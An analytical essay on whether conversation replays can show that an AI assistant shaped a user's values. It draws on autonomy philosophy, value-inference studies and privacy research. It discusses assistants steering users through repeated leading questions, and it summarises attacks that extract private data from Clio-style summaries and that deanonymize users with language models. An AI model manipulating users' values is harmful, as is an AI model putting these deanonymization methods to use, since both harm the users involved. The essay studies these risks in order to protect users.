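The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one version on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but when they set selling prices, about 88% asked more for the bet with the big prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other one.

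If people are reporting a preference they already had, choosing and pricing should give the same ranking. Slovic says the rankings differ because each kind of question draws attention to different features. People start from the amount they could win when they set a price, because a price is also an amount of money, whereas their choices depend more on the odds. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples include jobs and careers. In a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones, and being asked three questions about one's father would be quite a strong cue.

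In the job offer example, the woman may not have ranked family and money before the chat. If so, she formed a ranking with the original assistant and might have formed a different one with the neutral assistant. Neither 60 nor 24 would then measure how often women like her "really" put family first. Even if open questions led to the statement in 48 replays, she could have formed the value while answering instead of having held it for years. Some of this would happen without any steering, since people are often unsure of their preferences and change them as they decide, according to research that Simon and colleagues (2008) review.

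If this is right, it makes more sense to ask whether the assistant helped her construct the preference well than whether it found the right one. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors can't simply give a patient the facts and wait for a decision if the way they present the facts helps create that decision. MacLean wanted doctors to take part in this process consciously, but without dominating. By that standard, an assistant that raised both the father and the pension and let the woman reconsider each would do better than one that returned to the father three times, even if both led to the same sentence.

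One serious objection is that economists eventually eliminated the reversals between choosing and pricing in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. That might mean that people have stable preferences but need practice to express them. It might equally mean that they learn to be consistent when inconsistency costs them money, and few people get to practise moving away from a parent. A more damaging objection is that these experiments show that people lack fixed rates of exchange between goods, and it doesn't follow that they lack values. The woman may have loved her father all her life without knowing how much salary she would give up to live near him. In that case, the conversation constructed the comparison in her statement, but she was already attached to him.

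### Endorsing a value and learning where it came from

Most philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, no longer think that a person's own values must be free of outside influence. Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that nobody is self-made. The hard part is saying which influences leave a value the person's own.

In Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether they want to be moved by it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that craving to win. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's description of the craving as "a force other than his own". A willing person has a second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular desire to lead to action. Frankfurt (2005) later wrote that when we take ourselves seriously, we don't accept ourselves "just as we come".

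On Frankfurt's account, the value in the job offer case is the woman's own if she wants her attachment to her father to settle the matter, even if she would never have thought of it without the assistant. Another woman might tell every assistant that family comes first because she feels guilty, while wishing she didn't act out of guilt. Her statement would persist across assistants, but on Frankfurt's account the desire behind it would conflict with her own will. Equating persistence with ownership would therefore misclassify both women's values.

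An assistant can produce the endorsement along with the desire. If its replies praise people who look after their parents, a user may come to want to be that sort of person. Christman raises the same objection to related theories, since manipulation can leave someone with a perfectly coherent set of desires. Replays could show how serious this problem is. Suppose that researchers ask each simulated woman who makes the statement whether she wants family to decide the matter, and that 50 of the 60 say yes with the original assistant and 20 of the 24 with the neutral one. The share is 83% both times, but the number who both state and endorse the value falls from 50 to 20, so the endorsement would depend on the assistant about as much as the statement did.

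On Christman's own account, whether a desire is the person's own depends on how it developed. The original version, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, has three conditions. First, the person didn't resist the desire's development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. The woman's value would fail the first condition if she would have resisted after noticing the third question about her father and thinking "it's steering me".

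Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* gives a later version, which depends on how she would feel about the value itself if she reflected on how it came about. The value fails if she would feel deeply alienated from it, meaning she would want to reject it and would experience it as something like an external force. Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone kidnapped and tortured her. If learning this would make her disown her devotion, she isn't autonomous with respect to it. But someone can think their parents were too strict and still accept how they turned out. Likewise, the woman could find the assistant's questions manipulative and still be glad that she stayed.

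A dependence of 0.36, measured by replay, would be part of the history she reflects on, along with the log and anything she remembers from before it. The measurement could help her decide whether she still stands by the value, but it couldn't settle the question on its own.

It also relies heavily on her reflection, which may mislead her. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who reflects on his love for his cousin and mistakes it for a friend's concern. A woman who learns that her statement mostly disappears when the conversation is rerun with another assistant might be embarrassed and disown a love for her father that she has always felt. Christman excludes reflection under distorting factors, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that discourages questions. But someone has to decide whether embarrassment or the lingering effect of three sympathetic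 replies is also a distorting factor, and that decision may settle the case.

Christman accepts that people often misjudge their own motives, and replies by distinguishing two kinds of authority. Someone has epistemic authority about her values if she is in the best position to know the facts about them, and normative authority if she is the one entitled to speak for them, whether or not she knows herself well. Christman needs normative authority for political debate. It seems right for an assistant too, which should generally take the woman's word for what she cares about. But researchers who want to know how she came to care about it need epistemic authority.

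*Beyond History* takes up Mele's argument that full autonomy concerns not only where an attitude came from but also whether people keep it autonomously and how it influences what they do. If the woman took the value from an assistant in March, but by October has thought it through again and still visits her father every Sunday, its origin seems much less important. A blameless origin wouldn't do much to make the value her own if she couldn't explain why she still acts on it.

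### Asking the person

Researchers could also ask her whether she held the value before the chat, whether she still holds it, and whether she minds how she came to it. The theories above need her answers, since no number of replays can show what she would endorse. But she may not remember what she thought before, and Christman points out that people tend to search their memories selectively for evidence of traits they would like to have. Her answers also depend on what she has read by then, especially if an AI has already told her what her values are.

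In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people judge such an account. Twenty people, most of them in their early twenties, chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4 and prompted to behave like a good friend. They also filled in a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A language model then answered the same items on their behalf, using only their chats, and the participants discussed the results in a long interview.

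The rank correlation between the model's scores and people's own scores was about 0.58, and 63.6% of its answers were within one point on the six-point scale. Part of that agreement may come from values that most people share. A model that knew nothing about someone could still guess that they care more about their friends than about dominating people. The study also reports, for each value, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.48, with a median of 0.26, so the model was considerably worse at telling these 20 people apart than the correlation suggests.

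By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. But in a blind comparison, 15 preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the model's. Yun and colleagues treat such judgments as evidence of how people perceived the AI, because a fluent explanation can be convincing without being accurate.

One participant had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 in importance. The model rated it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment. They are probably right, since not mentioning national security to a chatbot is weak evidence of not caring about it. (For the same reason, a value that disappears in a replay may only have gone unmentioned.) But he might also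 have noticed something true about himself, and the researchers can't tell which from his words.

Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* that some participants also found the explanations so persuasive that they immediately revised their view of themselves. Others had better reasons to change their answers. One woman, for example, realised that she had misread some of the questions.

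People can, however, reject an account of themselves that is badly wrong. The model also answered personal questions in each participant's voice and in the voice of someone with opposite values. Without knowing which was which, participants rated the imitations 4.83 out of 6 for resemblance to themselves and the opposites 2.27. It is harder to reject an account that is wrong but plausible, and almost anyone would find "you only said that because the assistant kept asking" plausible.

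So researchers should ask the woman about her value before they show her any replay results, and preferably before she discusses it with the original assistant again. They could also measure how much an explanation of where the value came from changes people's answers. Volunteers who had all made the statement about family would be randomly assigned to read nothing, to read that the assistant probably produced the value, or to read that they had probably held it all along. The researchers would have to tell them afterwards that the explanations were assigned at random. If 70% of the people who read nothing called the value their own, compared with 45% of those who read that the assistant probably produced it and 85% of those who read that they had probably always held it, the difference between the two explanations would be 40 percentage points. Agreement from someone who had already read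 the replay results would then be poor evidence that the results were right.

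## What replay costs the user in privacy

To count value statements, a company can have a model read each log once and write a few labels, then work only from the labels, much as Huang and colleagues did. Replay can't work from labels because it needs the woman's own words in every run. Its purpose is also to generate statements about her values that she never made.

### What happens to one woman's log

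Besides the job offer and her father, who never used the assistant, a real opening message would probably mention the firm's name, two salaries and something about his health. Whoever runs the replay has to keep this text word for word until the last run finishes, and longer if anyone wants to repeat the test. Estimating the background rate also requires other people's opening messages, up to 100 in the basic design, although nobody is asking where those people got their values.

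The text may also go to other companies. In the design with seven comparison assistants, Company B would receive the woman's opening 100 times and other users' openings another 100 times. If the user simulator or the classifier runs on another company's model, that company would receive the openings too. An assistant with web search might put her details into its queries, so researchers should switch search off. If she has an account with Company B, the company could compare the opening with what she has written there under her own name.

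The profile that researchers write to limit user drift also puts the user's privacy at risk. If they take the details from her log, they gather remarks scattered over several messages into one compact description, which is more revealing than any of the messages. Invented life histories are safer, but they are still guesses about a real person, and a few of the 100 may be right.

Replay also attributes statements to the user that she never made. Each transcript starts with a message she really wrote and continues in something like her style. In one replay, the simulated user puts family first. In another, with the assistant tuned towards career success, she might write that she is tired of arranging her life around her father. If the real user's brother came across that file, he would probably believe she wrote all of it, because the opening message is real.

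The recurrence rates are sensitive too. A result such as 71 replays with the family-tuned assistant against 15 with the career-tuned one amounts to a claim that she is easy to influence on this subject, and it records what influences her. A recruiter who wanted her to take the job could use that record. If the simulator is wrong about her, the record also contains a false claim that she would find hard to dispute.

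### What leaves an aggregate system

Anthropic built Clio to study conversations without anyone reading them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), a model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted help with. Clio converts the answers to one question into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and groups conversations with similar answers. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore on a map. The woman's conversation might be in a group called "Decide whether to relocate for work", and an analyst would see the title, the summary and a count.

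Clio has four layers of protection. The model is instructed to leave out private information when it answers the questions. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and the model is again instructed to leave out private information when it summarises each remaining group. Finally, a model removes any summaries that still contain private information, including anything that would point to a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries. They offer no mathematical guarantee, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

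Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has started running it for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received summaries and tallies but no conversations. Anthropic's staff checked every summary before release and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of them. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

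Anthropic judges its releases by three criteria from draft European guidelines. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, match it with information held elsewhere, or draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. Replaying the woman's log is meant to produce such a conclusion about her, so publishing her result would fail the third criterion even if nothing leaked, though an average over thousands of users could pass.

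Anthropic also thinks that combining its studies would be an ineffective way to identify someone, because each study uses a new random sample from a different period. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. Researchers using replay reuse the same sample whenever they add a comparison assistant, and they follow users over time if they look for the origin of a value in earlier chats.

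Aggregate systems can also invent views for people. Anthropic warns researchers that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when it has almost no evidence. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer that someone dislikes running because they wanted book recommendations. That guess becomes part of a tally, whereas in a replay it would appear as a first-person sentence below the user's own message.

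### Leaks from systems that publish only summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. They mixed 100 invented medical chats with real conversations from WildChat, then added chats of their own to make the system reveal each patient's illness. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. A language model with only those facts guessed the illness correctly 22% of the time. An attacker who could also read Clio's summaries got 39% right when Clio ran on Claude models and 81% when it ran on Qwen models. When the attacker answered only if the summary clearly matched, the answers were almost always correct and covered up to 65% of the patients.

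The attack worked less often in larger samples. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26 of the 100 patients when the system analysed 1,000 chats, and 2 when it analysed 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues also tested Clio's final check on the smaller sample. Across four families of models, it flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed an illness. More than half of them got the best possible privacy score, partly because they contained no names.

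Anthropic considers such attacks impractical on the real system because outsiders learn the sampling period only after a study is over, and their chats would have to be picked at random from a very large number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design in advance. This is a reasonable objection to relying on secrecy, but it doesn't show that anyone has extracted a real user's data this way.

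In the first step, which the attackers didn't control, the Claude model had instructions to remove identifying information from its description of each chat, but 53% of the descriptions still gave the patient's gender and 22% gave the age. This finding is more useful for replay, because researchers who ask a model to remove such information from the woman's opening before a replay would be relying on the same ability.

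*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler kind of leak by planting unique strings, such as made-up email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic one-message conversations. When the summaries quoted example messages, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings revealed at least one. Publishing only groups of 25 or more conversations and redacting the summaries reduced this to zero, but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the redaction software searched for patterns like those of the planted strings and would have missed "my dad, who used to run the bakery by the station". Every replay transcript quotes its user in full, so this weakness matters more for replay than for a system that can stop quoting people.

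### Whether removing names protects an opening

Suppose the researchers remove all names before sending the woman's opening to Company B. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, tested whether a company could still recognise its own users. They treated the most recent quarter of two collections of conversations as anonymous, then used embeddings to try to match them with known users' earlier conversations. They set the matching threshold to wrongly match at most 10% of the people with no earlier conversations on file.

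At that threshold, it correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 people in SWE-Chat, a collection of sessions with coding agents. In WildChat, which is closer to ordinary chat, it did so for up to about 10% of users, compared with no more than 1% for random guessing. A match in WildChat is still weak evidence. If the company had earlier chats from half of the users, it would correctly match at most about 10% of that half and wrongly match about 10% of the other half, so roughly half of the people it matched would be wrong matches. The figures also count a person as identified if any of their conversations matches, so the risk from a single opening is lower.

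Longer conversations reveal more about the user. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that a search for "knee pain" reveals little, but an assistant will ask how the injury happened, and the user may reply with a date, a place and a sport. They masked the names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people, then gave the conversations to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining affiliation, location, research topic and the timing of events, none of which was enough alone. Because the conversations were chosen for touching on private matters, this one success shows that such identification can happen but not how often.

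In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to find the accounts of 987 LinkedIn users on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the forum accounts. When they required 90% of their method's answers to be correct, it found 68.3% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. These people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the forum, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The method also used whole posting histories. When Lermen and colleagues matched people across Reddit film communities, again with 90% of answers correct, they found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

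A stranger therefore probably couldn't identify the woman from one opening without names, unless it contained something unusual. The risk rises if researchers keep her later messages, and rises further if they write a profile of her. Lermen and colleagues' method begins by summarising each person's posts into a biographical profile, so a replay profile would give an attacker part of that first step. Cutting the conversation after the first message is safer for privacy too. But these experiments all concern strangers and companies, and her brother or her manager could recognise her from the job, the city and the father without any software.

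### Data protection law and simulated statements

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The regulation treats scientific research as compatible, given suitable safeguards. The woman wrote her message to get advice about a job. Researchers studying how assistants affect people's values could reasonably rely on the research provision, but a company that ran replays to learn which assistant keeps people like her talking would have a much weaker case.

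The GDPR also prohibits processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, with exceptions that include explicit consent and some research. Wanting to live near one's father may well not count as a philosophical belief, but a study of thousands of users would include people who reveal religious beliefs, for example by writing that God commands us to honour our parents.

Information inferred about a person can also be sensitive personal data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied. False information about someone can also be personal data. So if a simulator generates a line in which the woman says she is staying because of her faith, and someone can connect the transcript with her, that line may be sensitive personal data about her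 even if she is an atheist. Researchers would find it hard to argue that the line describes only their simulator if they also published the result as a finding about her values.

### What each safeguard takes from the measurement

Removing names has little effect on the conversation, but removing everything that might identify someone can change it. If a placeholder replaces the city, an assistant can't compare rents, and it may use one of its three replies to ask where the job is. Substituting a city with similar rents, at a similar distance, would avoid both problems.

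Redaction is also weak protection if researchers train a simulator on users' messages. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic medical records, some of which listed a made-up drug. Software that removed names and addresses left the drug names, and models trained on the redacted records generally memorised them about as well as models trained on the originals. Having a model replace rare details with plausible fictional ones worked much better. In the job offer, though, the father may be one of those rare details. Replacing him with a sister would protect the woman somewhat, but would also change the fact whose effect the researchers want to measure.

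Rewording the opening without changing its content seems to make the replay less faithful while adding little privacy. In *SWE-WhatIf*, the simulator's average similarity to the real users fell from 49.1 to 45.1 on the rewritten sessions. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting messages in a standard style, or removing identifiers and stylistic quirks, barely reduced their success at matching users. Fully synthetic openings protect people better, provided that the model doesn't copy from real ones. We can use them to study how an assistant affects people who ask about job offers, but not to learn anything about this woman.

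Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let D be a set of data that includes the woman's, and D′ the same set with somebody else's data in place of hers. A randomised procedure M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(D′) is in S )

With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a user's data as without it. Anyone who reads the result therefore learns little about that user in particular.

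Researchers could publish the average dependence for n users this way by adding random noise. One person's measured dependence lies between −1 and 1, so replacing that person can change the average by at most 2/n. The standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero, with a scale of 2/(nε). The noise stays within about three times that scale 95% of the time. For ε = 1, this gives:

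| Users in the average | Margin from the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.0 |
| 20 | ±0.30 |
| 100 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | ±0.006 |

The noise barely changes the result for 1,000 users, but it makes the result for one woman meaningless, because dependence can only range from −1 to 1. The guarantee is supposed to work this way, and it means that no version of this method can both protect her and report whether her own statement depended on the assistant. If her opening serves as a control for other users, her data affect more of the published figures, which then need more noise. The guarantee covers only what researchers publish, so Company B would still have read her opening.

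Differential privacy is harder to apply to written summaries. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, a differentially private system similar to Clio. With Claude models and ε = 25, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. The improvement came partly from noise that made the system report illnesses nobody in the group had mentioned. Although the attack did worse, the formal guarantee provides almost no protection at this setting, because the factor e^ε in the definition is about 72 billion.

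Running every model on the original provider's servers would keep the openings away from other companies. The provider could still use its own models and any whose weights are public, so it could test non-directive, fixed-text and tuned assistants. It could not test commercial rivals that run only on their owners' servers. In the job-offer example, those were the assistants from Companies B and C, which provided the only evidence about what she would have said to another assistant she might actually have used. The provider would also be testing its own product. The Anthropic pilot suggests a partial remedy, in which outside researchers design the replays, try them on WildChat, and then have the provider run them on private logs. The researchers could check the WildChat transcripts for user drift, but they would have to trust that the simulator behaves similarly on the private ones.

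Deleting the transcripts and keeping only the rates would remove the simulated messages, which the woman never wrote. But nobody could then correct the labels if the classifier turned out to have mistaken talk about fathers for value statements. Researchers should therefore have people label a sample from each assistant before deleting anything, although this means someone reads those simulated messages. They should also pool the rates across users, because a rate stored beside the woman's account number would still be a claim about her.

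A minimum group size has to count people as well as conversations, because a hundred replays of one person's conversations would pass a rule that counts only conversations. Clio's rule covers both accounts and conversations. Even a large group can reveal one member. In Anthropic's example, 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Larger minimums reduce this risk, but they remove rare values first, and those may be the ones an assistant is most likely to have introduced.

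Consent is the only safeguard that leaves the measurement of an individual intact. The 16 developers who read their replays in *SWE-WhatIf* had supplied the sessions, and the replays were useful to them, since 14 changed how they ranked the agents. Researchers running a similar study of values could ask for consent after a conversation ends, so that the request doesn't affect what people write. They should ask separately about using people's exact words, sending those words to named companies, building a profile, and generating statements in the person's voice. People don't learn that a model will impersonate them from a general setting that lets a company use chats to improve its models. They should also be able to see their results, withdraw them, or choose never to learn them. A woman who writes about her father can agree to all of this for herself but not for him, so researchers should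 still remove what they can about him.

Asking for consent makes the sample less representative, because people with the most private reasons for a decision are probably the least likely to agree. Suppose that 30% of users consent and their average dependence is 0.10, while the average among the rest is 0.30. The study would report 0.10, when the average for all users is 0.24. A provider could check for this by running replays for everyone on its own servers and releasing only noisy averages for the two groups, but it would then be replaying the conversations of people who had refused. It would be better to offer those people a less intrusive option, such as letting the provider use a synthetic opening based on theirs, and to report how many declined that too.
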